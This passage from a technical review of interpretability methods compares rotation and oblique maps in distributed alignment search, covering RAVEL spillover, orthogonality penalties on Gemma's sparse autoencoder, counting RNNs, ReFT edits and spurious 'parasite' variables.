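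Rotations did better on multiple-choice questions. Each prompt states an object's colour and offers four lettered options. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. If we swap only the position, the model should answer with the letter at that position in the base prompt. DAS reached 93% in Gemma and 91% in Llama at the best layer, so a rotation can separate some pairs of variables well.

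Part of that separation comes from depth, however. Copying the whole activation already gave 77% and 68% at the best layer, presumably because the model computes the position some layers before it retrieves the letter. The benchmark also makes position and letter unrelated by shuffling them independently, whereas a city's country largely determines its language.

Later entries have raised some of the scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the same benchmark in which one team entered two methods for finding variables and improved on the baselines with low-dimensional and nonlinear maps. This could mean that some variables are encoded nonlinearly. But unrestricted nonlinear maps can succeed on any network, so a higher score from a more flexible map is weak evidence of this by itself.

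Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, used only orthonormal directions for that reason. In their method, the researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and gives a rule for how a swap should change them, and the method takes the target probabilities from the unaltered model. For a city's continent, the rule is to take the source's answer if the prompt asks about the continent and to keep the base's answer otherwise. The method therefore doesn't need an algorithm that computes the right answer for every pair. With equal data and training, it performed about as well as supervised alignment.

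### Other explanations for spillover

The RAVEL results look like what overlapping features would produce. In the earlier example with two features 53° apart, a rotation swap could set feature 1 correctly or leave feature 2 unchanged, but not both. Training on cause alone favours setting feature 1 correctly, and adding the isolation term shifts the result towards leaving feature 2 unchanged. Llama 2's city attributes followed this pattern, with isolation rising by 38 points and cause falling by 16.

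As expected, cause scores generally rose and isolation scores fell as the subspace dimension k increased, because a rotation that covers more dimensions copies more of the overlapping features together.

But a network can produce the same pattern without any overlap if it computes one attribute from another after the layer where the swap happens. Suppose Llama stores the country at layer 16 and later uses it to find the language. Moving Paris to Japan should then change the answer to "Japanese", so even a swap that altered only the stored country would fail the isolation test. *SAEBench* (2025), which adapts RAVEL to compare sparse autoencoders, uses this case as its example of success, where the model should place Paris in Japan and still answer that people there speak French. This target is right only if the two attributes are separate variables in the network.

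Verbs are probably the clearest case. A network can derive both "escaped" and "escapes" from a representation of the verb, and may never store the two forms separately at the layer in question. There would then be only one variable to swap, and no choice of directions could change the past-tense form alone.

The wording of the answers also affects the measured spillover. Time zones in RAVEL usually begin with the name of a continent, as in "America/Chicago". When plain DAS swapped the continent, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases, partly because the two answers often share a word.

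One reason for low cause scores is that the experiments change only a single token position. *HyperDAS* (2025) notes that information about an entity isn't always at the last token of its name, and the model can still read the original from the other tokens. Copying the entire activation averaged 40.5 in RAVEL, so its cause score averaged at most 81, which means that even replacing everything at that position failed at least 19% of the time.

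Unfamiliar entities are another possible cause. At layer 7, linear classifiers identified the country of unseen cities 78% of the time and the latitude 18% of the time. But unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because multi-task DAS had a cause score of only 55.4 on new prompts about cities it had seen in training.

The scores therefore show that rotation swaps spill over a lot, but not how much of the spillover comes from the angles between features. Separating the two would take an oblique map trained with the same two-part loss, on the same pairs and with the same k. If overlap is the main problem, cause and isolation should both rise on new cities and prompts. If the model derives one attribute from another, the extra freedom should make little difference. (The comparison would also have to allow for the oblique map's additional parameters.)

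None of the experiments above includes such a map. The sparse autoencoders come closest, because their read and write directions can differ. But they are trained for reconstruction and sparsity, and the swap is limited to the resulting features. In RAVEL's version, the model also continues from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which adds an error unrelated to the swap.

A high score wouldn't prove that features are at right angles either, since a compromise rotation can hide a large overlap.

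### Making the features orthogonal instead

We could change the network so that its features overlap less, instead of fitting the map to overlapping features. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) try this in *Superposition Without Interference?*, starting with a theorem about how much damage overlap can do.

The setup has n features whose values z are stored as h = Az, where the columns of A are the features' directions, each of length 1. The network reads each feature along its own direction, so its estimates are Aᵀh = AᵀAz = Gz, where G is the matrix of inner products between the directions. A matrix C turns feature values into scores for the possible outputs, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities. If the network read the features perfectly, the scores would be Cz, but they are actually CGz.

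Now add δ to feature j. Let p be the output probabilities that perfect reading would give after this change, and p̂ the ones the network gives. The *mean squared overlap* of the features is

μ = (sum of (a_i·a_j)² over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)).

If we average over the choice of j, the theorem states that

average of E|p − p̂|² ≤ ½‖C‖² E|(G − I)z|² + ½‖C‖² δ² (n − 1)μ,

where ‖C‖ is the most that C can stretch any vector. The first term is interference that was there before the change, and the second is spillover from the change itself.

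The proof starts from the difference between the two sets of scores after the change, which is C(G − I)(z + δe_j), where e_j has a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. After the softmax, the two sets of probabilities are at most half as far apart as the scores. Squaring this bound and applying |u + v|² ≤ 2|u|² + 2|v|² gives one term for z and one for δe_j. The entries of (G − I)e_j are the overlaps between feature j and every other feature, and the sum of their squares is (n − 1)μ on average.

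For the two features at 53°, adding 1 to feature 1 raises the reading of feature 2 by 0.6. The square of this error is 0.6² = 0.36, which equals (n − 1)μ.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the network reads along a_i. A network that read those two features along the rows of A⁻¹ would recover both exactly, despite their overlap. So the theorem gives a reason to want orthogonal features if the network reads and writes each feature along the same direction, and a rotation swap has that same constraint.

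The argument behind the Welch bound also limits how far μ can fall, giving (n − 1)μ ≥ n/d − 1. For the 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions that Miller and colleagues use, the root-mean-square overlap must be at least 0.0205, compared with 0.0208 for random directions. A penalty on overlap can therefore help only if the features start out with more overlap than random directions.

Miller and colleagues also simulated 12 features in 8 dimensions, and the output error was smaller when the overlap was smaller. They note that the bounds weren't tight in the simulation, so the theorem is better for comparing arrangements of features than for predicting the size of an error.

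### The experiment on Gemma

The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Miller and colleagues took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features that keeps only the 20 largest readings at each token, and trained it further on mathematical problems. They added a penalty to its loss, equal to λ times the sum of the squared inner products between decoder columns. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 random features at each step. They trained four versions, with λ = 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

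They then inserted the autoencoder after layer 13, so that the later layers received only its output. They froze the decoder and fine-tuned the rest of the autoencoder and the language model's attention weights, so that the model could adapt to its new features.

Overlap was highest without the penalty and fell steadily as λ increased, so these features don't become orthogonal on their own. This result concerns the decoder's directions, which may differ from those the original network used. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was about the same for all four versions.

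One experiment tested interventions on 12 features that stand for male first names, such as Mike and Jason. It covered every replacement of one name with another in 30 GSM8K problems about a man or boy, which makes 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. Wherever the original name's feature was active, the intervention set it to zero and set the new name's feature to a fixed value of 200. The model should then solve the same problem about a different person.

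The strongest penalty increased the share of solutions containing the new name from 62.2% to 74.9%. Accuracy on the problems stayed between 60.1% and 65.8% for every penalty and every inserted value from 10 to 500. Miller and colleagues chose an inserted value of 200 from the range in which the old name almost always disappeared.

They repeated the test with five animals and five locations. The table compares results with no penalty to results with the strongest penalty, at an inserted value of 200. Text overlap is the share of the original solution that reappears, in order, in the new one. Feature shift measures how much the mix of active features changed, so lower is better.

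| Swapped concept | Correct answers | New word appears | Text overlap | Feature shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | No significant change | 62.2% → 74.9% | 0.763 → 0.773 | 0.222 → 0.214 |
| Animals | 62.8% → 72.5% | 90.6% → 93.4% | 0.761 → 0.819 | 0.259 → 0.246 |
| Locations | About 91% for both | About 60% → 56% | 0.898 → 0.894 | 0.236 → 0.182 |

In RAVEL's terms, how often the new name appears is a cause score, while the other columns are closer to isolation scores. For first names, the penalty mainly improved cause, although the theorem is about spillover and the improvement should have been mainly in isolation. Text overlap and feature shift improved only slightly under the strongest penalty, and both were worse under the two weaker penalties than under none. The results for animals support the theory better, since more answers stayed correct and more of the text stayed the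 same. For locations, the new word appeared no more often with the penalty, but Miller and colleagues point out that solutions often don't need to mention the location.

The test of isolation is also easy to pass. A person's name has no effect on the answer to an arithmetic problem, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, so a correct answer shows only that the swap didn't cause general damage. RAVEL is a stricter test because its questions are about attributes closely related to the target.

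The true uncertainty is larger than the reported intervals because the 3,960 cases reuse the same 30 problems and 12 names, and there was only one training run for each penalty. But in a second experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B, the new name again appeared more often as the penalty increased, with no significant loss of accuracy.

The version with the strongest penalty also used fewer features, about two-thirds as many as the version without a penalty, so some of the benefit may come from storing fewer features instead of arranging them better.

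Miller and colleagues got this result on a model they had changed by forcing its activations through 20 features at a time and retraining it to work that way. This may be a good way to build models that are easier to edit, but it doesn't show how the original Gemma represents a name. They also didn't run DAS on the altered models, so it is still unknown whether a rotation swap would spill over less after the penalty.

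## Learned invertible maps compared with rotations

The language-model experiments on city attributes and names didn't compare a rotation with an oblique map trained on the same swaps. Grant and colleagues made that comparison on much smaller networks that had learned to count, replacing the rotation in DAS with a learned invertible matrix.

### The counting task

Each input begins with 1 to 20 demonstration tokens, followed by a trigger token. The network then has to produce as many response tokens as there were demonstration tokens and stop. No token names a number, so the network has to keep track of the count.

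Most of the networks were GRUs and LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a state vector from each step to the next. The swaps act on that vector. Grant and colleagues trained five networks for each condition to more than 99% accuracy.

They considered two algorithms:

- **One counter.** *Count* goes up with each demonstration token and down with each response token. *Phase* records whether the trigger has appeared. The algorithm stops when Count reaches 0 in the response phase.
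- **Two counters.** *Demo Count* and *Resp Count* both go up, and the algorithm stops when they are equal. (It also has a Phase variable.)

Both algorithms solve the task, so we can distinguish them only by swapping variables. Suppose the base has processed three demonstration tokens and one response token, and the source has processed two of each. If we replace the base's Count with the source's, it becomes 0, and the network should stop at once. If we replace Demo Count instead, it becomes two, and the network should produce one more response token because it has produced only one so far. A swap passes only if the network produces every later response token correctly and stops at the right point.

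One version of the task has three kinds of demonstration token and a different response token. Another uses a single token for both, so the current token doesn't identify the phase.

### The linear map

Grant and colleagues call a rotation an orthogonal alignment function. Their replacement, a linear alignment function, is f(h) = X(h + b), where

X = (MMᵀ + εI)S, with ε = 0.1.

M is a learned square matrix, S is a learned diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, and b is a learned vector that cancels in a swap. The eigenvalues of MMᵀ are never negative, so adding 0.1 to each guarantees that X has an inverse.

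This formula doesn't cover all invertible matrices. For a state of 128 numbers, a general matrix has 16,384 free entries, but X has only about 8,400 degrees of freedom because its first factor is symmetric.

It also leaves out nearly all the swaps that a rotation can make, so a linear map of this kind could score lower than a rotation even after a perfect search.

M starts with very small entries, so X is nearly diagonal at first. The earliest swaps in training are therefore close to swaps of ordinary neurons.

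### The scores

The table gives IIA in percent for swaps of 16 or 64 coordinates, whichever did better. Grant and colleagues trained a separate map for each variable.

| Network and tokens | Map | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, different tokens | Rotation | 95 | 94 | 48 | 42 |
| GRU, different tokens | Linear | 99 | 99 | 92 | 92 |
| GRU, same token | Rotation | 37 | 37 | 25 | 40 |
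| GRU, same token | Linear | 99 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| LSTM, different tokens | Rotation | 99 | 99 | 54 | 54 |
| LSTM, different tokens | Linear | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99 |
| LSTM, same token | Rotation | 96 | 95 | 86 | 80 |
| LSTM, same token | Linear | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |

When the tokens differ, rotations find one counter but not two. When the tokens are the same, rotations fail on GRUs for both algorithms but work well on LSTMs. Linear maps score above 90% in every case.

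Grant and colleagues conclude from the high linear scores on the same-token GRUs that Count and Phase can be recovered from the state and controlled, but not that these networks have distinct Count and Phase variables in the way the different-token networks do.

### How much of the gap comes from overlap

Overlap could produce a gap this large. Suppose a state holds Count and Phase along two directions 53° apart, so h = ca₁ + pa₂ with a₁·a₂ = 0.6. Phase p is 0 before the trigger and 1 after it, and the network rounds c to the nearest whole number. A rotation swap along a₁ does not change Phase, but it makes the count wrong by 0.6 whenever the base and source are in different phases. The network rounds to the wrong number in those cases, so the swap fails on about half of all pairs.

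Tilting the direction slightly doesn't fix this, because a difference of 10 or 15 in Count would then also affect Phase. In the earlier example with two true-or-false features, a compromise direction passed every test. A variable with 21 possible values leaves much less room for such a compromise, but an oblique map could still pass every test here.

Grant and colleagues also found that, in a different-token GRU, swaps of Count under a rotation failed more often when the counts were large or far apart. Overlap would have this effect, since spillover is proportional to the difference between the source and the base. But small counts were also more common in the training data, which could explain the pattern without overlap.

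The Phase score for the same-token GRUs suggests that part of the gap between 37% and 99% is due to the search for a rotation, not to the requirement that directions be orthogonal. Every complete trial has as many demonstration tokens as response tokens, and the swap positions were sampled uniformly from both. The base and the source are therefore in the same phase about half the time, and in those cases a swap that changes nothing passes. A rotation could score about 50% by choosing 16 coordinates that the network barely uses. The trained rotations scored only 37%, so training probably missed better ones.

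The same-token task also has only 230 distinct states, each with one activation. Before the trigger, the state depends only on how many tokens have appeared, which gives 20 possibilities. After it, the state depends on the number of demonstrations and the number of responses so far, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 more. With 10,000 training pairs, almost all of the 230 activations appear in training many times. The held-out swaps combine these activations in new ways but don't test the map on new activations.

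With so few activations, a free read direction can often fit labels that follow no real pattern. By a standard counting result, if 230 points in 128 dimensions have no special arrangement and each is labelled true or false at random, a flat boundary can separate the two groups more than 95% of the time. Real activations aren't arranged like that, and a successful swap also needs a suitable write direction. But training the map without certain counts and then testing it on them would be more convincing. Grant and colleagues trained and tested the networks this way, leaving 4, 9, 14 and 17 out of training, but they drew the counts for the swaps uniformly.

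### Two algorithms with high scores

On the same-token task, linear maps scored 97–99% on the variables of both algorithms, so we can't use these scores to determine which algorithm a network uses. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a high IIA under a linear map may be less diagnostic than one under a rotation.

The proposed explanation is that Count equals Demo Count minus Resp Count, and that a linear map, unlike a rotation, can express one variable as a linear combination of the others.

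This explains how a network with two counters could pass the tests for one counter. It doesn't explain how a network with one counter could pass the tests for two, because we can't recover two numbers from their difference. For example, a source with two demonstrations and two responses has a Count of 0, and so does a source with five of each. But if we swap Demo Count from each source into the base with three demonstrations and one response, the base should produce one more response in the first case and four more in the second. A state that held only Count and Phase couldn't produce these different results.

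So the high scores for Demo Count imply that the state still contains the original number of demonstrations in some form. The network may not be using it. For example, suppose the state is h = (C, D), where C is the remaining count and D is the number of demonstrations, and every later step uses only C. With R for the number of responses so far, C = D − R and

h = D(1, 1) + R(−1, 0).

The directions for Demo Count and Resp Count are 135° apart. An oblique map can swap Demo Count exactly by reading along r = (0, 1) and writing along w = (1, 1). For the base (2, 3) and the source (0, 2), the swap subtracts w from the base and gives (1, 2), so one response remains, as the two-counter algorithm predicts. Demo Count passes every such test, but it is a spurious variable because the network never uses D after the trigger.

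A rotation can't make that swap, because the directions of Demo Count and Resp Count aren't at right angles. It can still swap Count by exchanging the first coordinate. A network like this would therefore score high on Count but low on Demo Count and Resp Count under a rotation, and high on all three under an oblique map, as the GRUs and LSTMs with different tokens do.

If a network kept two counters at right angles, with h = (D, R), rotations could swap Demo Count and Resp Count along the axes. They could also swap Count along (0.71, −0.71), since the coordinate along that direction is proportional to D − R. So if rotations score well on Count and badly on the two separate counters, that is some evidence that the network keeps one counter. If they score well on both, as they nearly do for the same-token LSTMs, the result is ambiguous even without oblique maps.

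### An algorithm that linear maps match less well

To check that linear maps can't match every algorithm, Grant and colleagues tested a third algorithm, based partly on the seemingly unusual behavior of a same-token GRU. In a plot of its two main components, the GRU's state moved along a line during the demonstrations. After the trigger, it went back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the number of demonstrations.

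The matching algorithm has a variable called *Progress*. With five demonstrations, Progress rises to 5, and the trigger resets it to 0. Each response then adds 20/5 = 4, and the algorithm stops when Progress reaches 20.

Linear maps sometimes fail. For Progress, they reached 72.2% on a different-token GRU and 89.4% on the same-token GRU that inspired the algorithm. Each figure comes from one network. A rotation reached 58.1% on this algorithm. During the response phase, Progress equals 20R/D, which isn't a linear function of the two counts, so a linear map can't compute it from them as it can Count.

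I think this is a weak negative control for the same-token network, because the algorithm was meant to describe that network. A score of 89.4% could mean that the network partly implements the algorithm.

The paper's small transformers would have made a better control. Grant and colleagues prove that their two layers are too few to pass a running count from token to token, so the networks recompute the answer from earlier tokens at each step. Replacing the whole activation after the first layer with one from another input left the behaviour unchanged in about 96% of tests, and rotations at that point scored only 11–13% on Count. The paper doesn't report results for linear maps on these networks. If a linear map did score well on Count, it would almost certainly have to push the activation outside its normal range, because replacing one normal activation with another has so little effect.

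### Fewer coordinates and narrower networks

If Count were the difference between two linearly stored numbers, a linear map would need only one coordinate for it. Grant and colleagues also trained linear maps with a single coordinate, and the table compares their scores with the earlier scores for GRUs.

| Tokens | Coordinates swapped | Count | Phase | Demo Count | Resp Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
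| Different | 16 or 64 | 99 | 99 | 92 | 92 |
| Different | 1 | 94 | 86 | 76 | 83 |
| Same | 16 or 64 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 98 |
| Same | 1 | 68 | 87 | 51 | 89 |

When only one coordinate is swapped, count still does well with different tokens, which is consistent with a single number along a single direction. With the same token, it drops from 99% to 68%, so reaching 99% takes several coordinates, and the difference between two counts doesn't fully explain it. In 128 dimensions, an oblique swap has 254 free parameters for one coordinate, 3,584 for 16 and 8,192 for 64.

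Grant and colleagues speculate that rotations do better in wider networks because variables there are closer to right angles. If so, the advantage of linear maps over rotations should shrink as networks get wider, and the learned directions for Count and Phase should get closer to a right angle. The paper doesn't report either measurement.

It does give one example from a narrow network, an LSTM with a 20-dimensional state. A linear map with one coordinate reached 82.6% on Count and 84.7% on Phase. Grant and colleagues chose a linear map for this network because it did better than a rotation with one coordinate, which fits the conjecture. However, they don't give the rotation's score. Swapping the two neurons that most visibly followed the count reached only 39.9%.

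This network also shows that a linear map can leave some interference. The Phase coordinate stayed near −1 during the demonstrations and became positive after the trigger, but during the responses it also varied with Count.

### Swaps between two networks

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extended DAS to swaps between two networks. It trains a separate map for each network so that the values of some coordinates can be copied from either network to the other, or between two inputs to the same network, and still produce the predicted behaviour.

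The method allows any invertible map, but the experiments used only rotations multiplied by a learned number, so they don't compare rotations with oblique maps. The number would cancel in a swap within one network. Between two networks, it can correct for a difference in scale, for example if one network stores the same count as a longer vector.

Grant's results show that orthogonality alone doesn't make a test strict. On GRUs trained with different tokens, the method did about as well as ordinary DAS, and both could transfer the behaviour with as few as four coordinates. Grant also compared them with *model stitching*, which learns a matrix that turns one network's activation into a complete replacement for the other's. The stitching matrix also had orthonormal rows, up to a scale factor, but it worked almost perfectly with a rank of only two.

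Stitching is easier than a DAS swap, which has to produce the right output while leaving the remaining coordinates unchanged. Stitching doesn't have to preserve any of the receiving network's activation. The matrix can also use parts of the first network's activation that the network itself doesn't use, and it only needs to produce one activation that works for each behaviour.

Using rotations may also have affected one of the findings. Grant transferred the count between GRUs trained on different tasks, including between different-token and same-token GRUs, and concluded that they represent numbers differently. But rotations had already done badly on Count within same-token GRUs, so poor transfer could come from the map rather than a difference in representation. Repeating the comparison with linear maps would help separate these explanations, though a high score would be open to the same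 doubts as before.

### Fine-tuning with and without right angles

Another comparison comes from fine-tuning, where the aim is to improve a model's answers and not to find its variables. *ReFT* (2024) adapted the rotation swap for this purpose in a method called LoReFT. There is no source input, so the method learns what to write. It changes an activation to

h_new = h + Rᵀ(Th + b − Rh),

where R has k orthonormal rows and T and b are learned. Multiplying by R shows that the chosen coordinates take the value Th + b. A variant called DiReFT drops the orthonormal rows and the subtraction:

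h_new = h + Uᵀ(Vh + b).

LoReFT had the higher average in all nine of the paper's comparisons, by 0.75 to 2 points. With LLaMA 7B, for example, it scored 80.2% against 79.0% on commonsense questions and 42.6% against 40.6% on arithmetic problems. This could be read as evidence that orthogonal directions suit language models.

But the two formulas describe exactly the same set of edits. To write a LoReFT edit as a DiReFT edit, set U = R and V = T − R. For the other direction, choose orthonormal rows R that span the rows of U, so that Uᵀ = RᵀK for some k × k matrix K. Then

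Uᵀ(Vh + b) = Rᵀ(KVh + Kb),

which is a LoReFT edit with T = KV + R and with Kb in place of b. The orthonormal rows only fix a convenient basis for the subspace that the edit writes into. LoReFT can also read along directions unrelated to that subspace, because T is unrestricted.

Both methods can make the same edits, so the difference in scores must come from training. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes the missing constraint and the missing subtraction as the main differences between the methods, but these change only the formulas, not which edits the methods can make. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (2026) sets up the same comparison for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and adds a third edit, h + UᵀVh, which is DiReFT without the constant b. It presents the comparison as a way to isolate the effects of orthogonality, the subtraction and the complexity of the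 projection, but the only difference in what the three can express is that the third lacks the constant.

Unlike these edits, rotation swaps and oblique swaps are different sets. But the fine-tuning results show that parametrizing a matrix differently can change a score by a point or two even when the set of possible edits stays the same. A fair comparison of swaps would therefore start both maps from the same point, for example by training a rotation first and then removing the orthogonality constraint.

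### Networks with known overlaps

None of these comparisons uses a network whose overlapping variables are known in advance. In the counting networks, Grant and colleagues infer the variables from the same swaps they use to compare the maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues compare rotations with slightly more flexible linear maps on addition and grammatical agreement, but they use pretrained language models. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, also by Sutter and colleagues, doesn't compare the two kinds of map, because the "linear" maps it tests are orthogonal matrices.

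If we built a network to store its variables along chosen directions, we could compare the learned read and write directions with the true ones instead of relying on IIA. A tight frame of equally active features would be a useful case, because swapping one coordinate with an oblique map is no more accurate there than with an orthogonal one. If an oblique map still scored higher on IIA, the extra score would have to come from something other than a more accurate swap.

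## How separate read and write directions produce spurious variables

A swap can produce the predicted output by linking two directions that the network itself never links. Such spurious variables are easy to create with oblique maps, but they can also arise under a rotation.

### A spurious variable under a rotation

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) build a spurious variable from two directions. The activation's value along the *disconnected* direction c differs between the base and the source, but no later part of the network reads it. Its value along the *dormant* direction u is the same in both, although changing it would change the output. Swapping the value along either direction alone therefore leaves the output unchanged.

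Suppose c and u have length 1 and are at right angles, and a rotation swap uses v = (c + u)/√2. If the source exceeds the base by D along c, the swap adds

[v·(h_s − h_b)] v = (D/√2) v = ½D c + ½D u.

The part along c doesn't affect the output, but the part along u does. So the swap measures a difference D along c and uses it to push the activation along u. Makelov and colleagues prove that equal weights work best. With weights cos α and sin α, the push is D cos α sin α, which is at most ½D. An oblique map has no such limit, because the read direction r = c and the write direction w = c + λu satisfy r·w = 1 for every λ and give a push of λD.

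The smallest example is a network with three neurons that copies its input. For an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is 2h₂ + h₃ = x. The third neuron carries the input to the output, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. If we replace the third neuron's value for an input of 1 with its value for an input of 5, the output is 5, as it should be. But swapping along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction gets a perfect score even though the swap leaves the third neuron unchanged.

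### Name positions in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences name two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name and copy it.

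The MLP of layer 8, which processes each token separately, sits between the two groups and seemed to contribute very little. It has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation lie in the *null space* of the output weights, the set of directions that those weights turn into zero. The directions at right angles to the null space make up the *row space*.

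DAS found one direction in the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The base and source differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful swap should make the model predict the repeated name. Without a swap, the model gives the correct name odds of about 33 to 1 over the repeated name, an average difference of 3.5 in log-odds. The table shows the percentage of that difference each swap removed. At 100% the two names are equally likely, and above 100% the repeated name is more likely.

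| What the swap copies | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the part that the output weights ignore, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The first row is stronger evidence that the MLP doesn't carry the position signal. If it did, copying its whole activation should also have moved the answer towards the repeated name, but this moved the answer slightly away from that name.

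Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in nearly every MLP between two parts of a network that pass a feature to each other. The MLP's neurons vary with the feature, and much of that variation lies in the large null space, where a swap can copy it.

### The dispute over null spaces

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which they helped develop, and reject the word "illusion". They argue that earlier layers write a variable along some direction, and that this direction need not avoid the null space of the weights that read it later. A faithful direction can therefore have a null-space part, and a test that penalises this will reject good explanations.

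They support this with a calculation on the three-neuron network. The row-space part of the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping from 5 into 1 along this part gives 1.8, a change of only 20% of the full distance from 1 to 5. By the row-space test, even the neuron that carries the input would be an illusion.

But the 20% is just the squared length of the shortened vector. A rotation swap needs a direction of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the subspace that the row-space part spans. Rescaled to length 1, the part is (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the swap gives exactly 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, but it removes the gap. (The spurious direction passes as well, because a single output has only one row-space direction. The test can't tell the two apart in this network.)

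In a larger layer, the rescaled test usually preserves the effect of a faithful direction. If the base and source differ only by Δ along the variable's direction a, a swap along the rescaled row-space part a_r adds Δa_r, which has the same effect through the later weights as Δa. For a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction, the row-space part is the dormant one, so the swap does nothing. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales, according to Wu and colleagues, so the fall from 46.7% to 13.5% is not an artefact of the shortening.

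Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a swap can remove a large share of the preference without coming close to changing the answer. For example, lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the preference. This is a fair warning about near-ties, but GPT-2 typically prefers the correct name here by 33 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, and that three contributions of this size would change the answer.

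The same disagreement arose over factual recall. Makelov and colleagues found single directions in GPT-2 XL that made the model give another fact's answer, and showed that such a swap is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the MLP's weights. This could explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that didn't seem to store them. Wu and colleagues replied that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it matched a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer and would probably fail on any other pair.

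The two sides' results agree on GPT-2's name positions. Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 4% in the MLP of layer 8, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and about 70% in the residual stream after the layer. So neither side thinks the MLP holds the variable. They disagree about whether a direction that partly works in the MLP is a false finding or a fact about the network's geometry.

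Even Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the spurious direction and the third neuron is artificial in the three-neuron network. Rotating the hidden layer makes the spurious direction play the third neuron's role. Wu and colleagues compare the network to computing x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. In GPT-2, the equivalent rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

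### Reading one variable and steering another

The reply shows that using a null space doesn't make a swap unfaithful. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues therefore base their account of spurious variables on whether the network relates the read and write directions.

The argument starts with an absurd grammar rule in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. After "The man next to the counter" the next word should be "is", and after "The woman next to the counter" it should be "are". No competent model follows this rule. Adding a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but a swap along a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number makes gender control the verb. Real models don't need the extra neuron, because they already represent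 gender to choose between "he" and "she".

The general definition uses two directions of length 1, with activations measured from a suitable centre:

- A *discriminative direction* p separates the inputs by some property. With a margin α > 0, p·h is above α for every input that has the property and below −α for every input that lacks it.
- A *steering direction* s controls the output. With a threshold β > 0, the network gives one kind of output whenever s·h is above β and the other kind whenever it is below −β.

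A *parasite feature* is a variable that a map creates by using p to move activations along s, although the two directions are causally independent in the network. Sutter and colleagues don't define this independence formally, but they believe either of two conditions is generally sufficient: the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, or moving along p doesn't affect where the output changes along s.

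The spurious directions that Makelov and colleagues describe are then a special case. In general, p can hold information that the network uses for other purposes, s can vary on ordinary inputs, and p and s need not be orthogonal.

### What each kind of map needs

For an invertible linear map, Sutter and colleagues choose

r = p and w = (1 − λρ)p + λs, where ρ = p·s.

This satisfies r·w = 1, so some invertible matrix performs the swap. The swap changes the steering value s·h by κ times the difference between the source and the base along p, where

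κ = w·s = ρ + λ(1 − ρ²).

The number λ is free, so κ can take any value. It has to meet two demands. When the base and source differ in the property, they are more than 2α apart along p, and the swap has to carry the activation past the threshold. If natural steering values reach at most m in size, a change of m + β is always enough, so 2ακ should be at least m + β. When the base and source share the property, the output should stay the same. If such inputs differ by at most q along p, and no natural steering value lies closer than g to a threshold, κq has to be less than g. A suitable κ exists if

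(m + β)/(2α) < g/q.

A weak signal along p is therefore enough if each group of inputs is tightly clustered, because the map can amplify it.

For a rotation, the natural choice is v = (p + s)/|p + s|. (The proof in the paper uses p − s, which pushes the output the wrong way under the paper's own definitions. The sum corrects this.) The steering value then changes by half the difference along p plus half the difference along s, and its new value is

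½ p·(h_s − h_b) + ½ s·(h_s + h_b).

If the source has the property and the base lacks it, this is more than α − m. It is sure to pass the threshold if

α > m + β.

So the separation along p must exceed the range of natural steering values plus the threshold. Sutter and colleagues also require that inputs with the same property differ by a combined total of less than 2g along both directions.

An example shows how much the conditions differ. Suppose p and s are at right angles, natural steering values lie between −1 and 1, and the output changes beyond ±3. Along p, inputs with the property lie between 0.5 and 0.6, and the others between −0.6 and −0.5. Then m = 1, β = 3, g = 2, α = 0.5 and q = 0.1. Any κ between 4 and 20 gives an oblique map that passes every test. The theorem for rotations requires α to be above 4, eight times its value here. No rotation within the plane of p and s can succeed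 in this example, because none can raise the steering value above 1.6.

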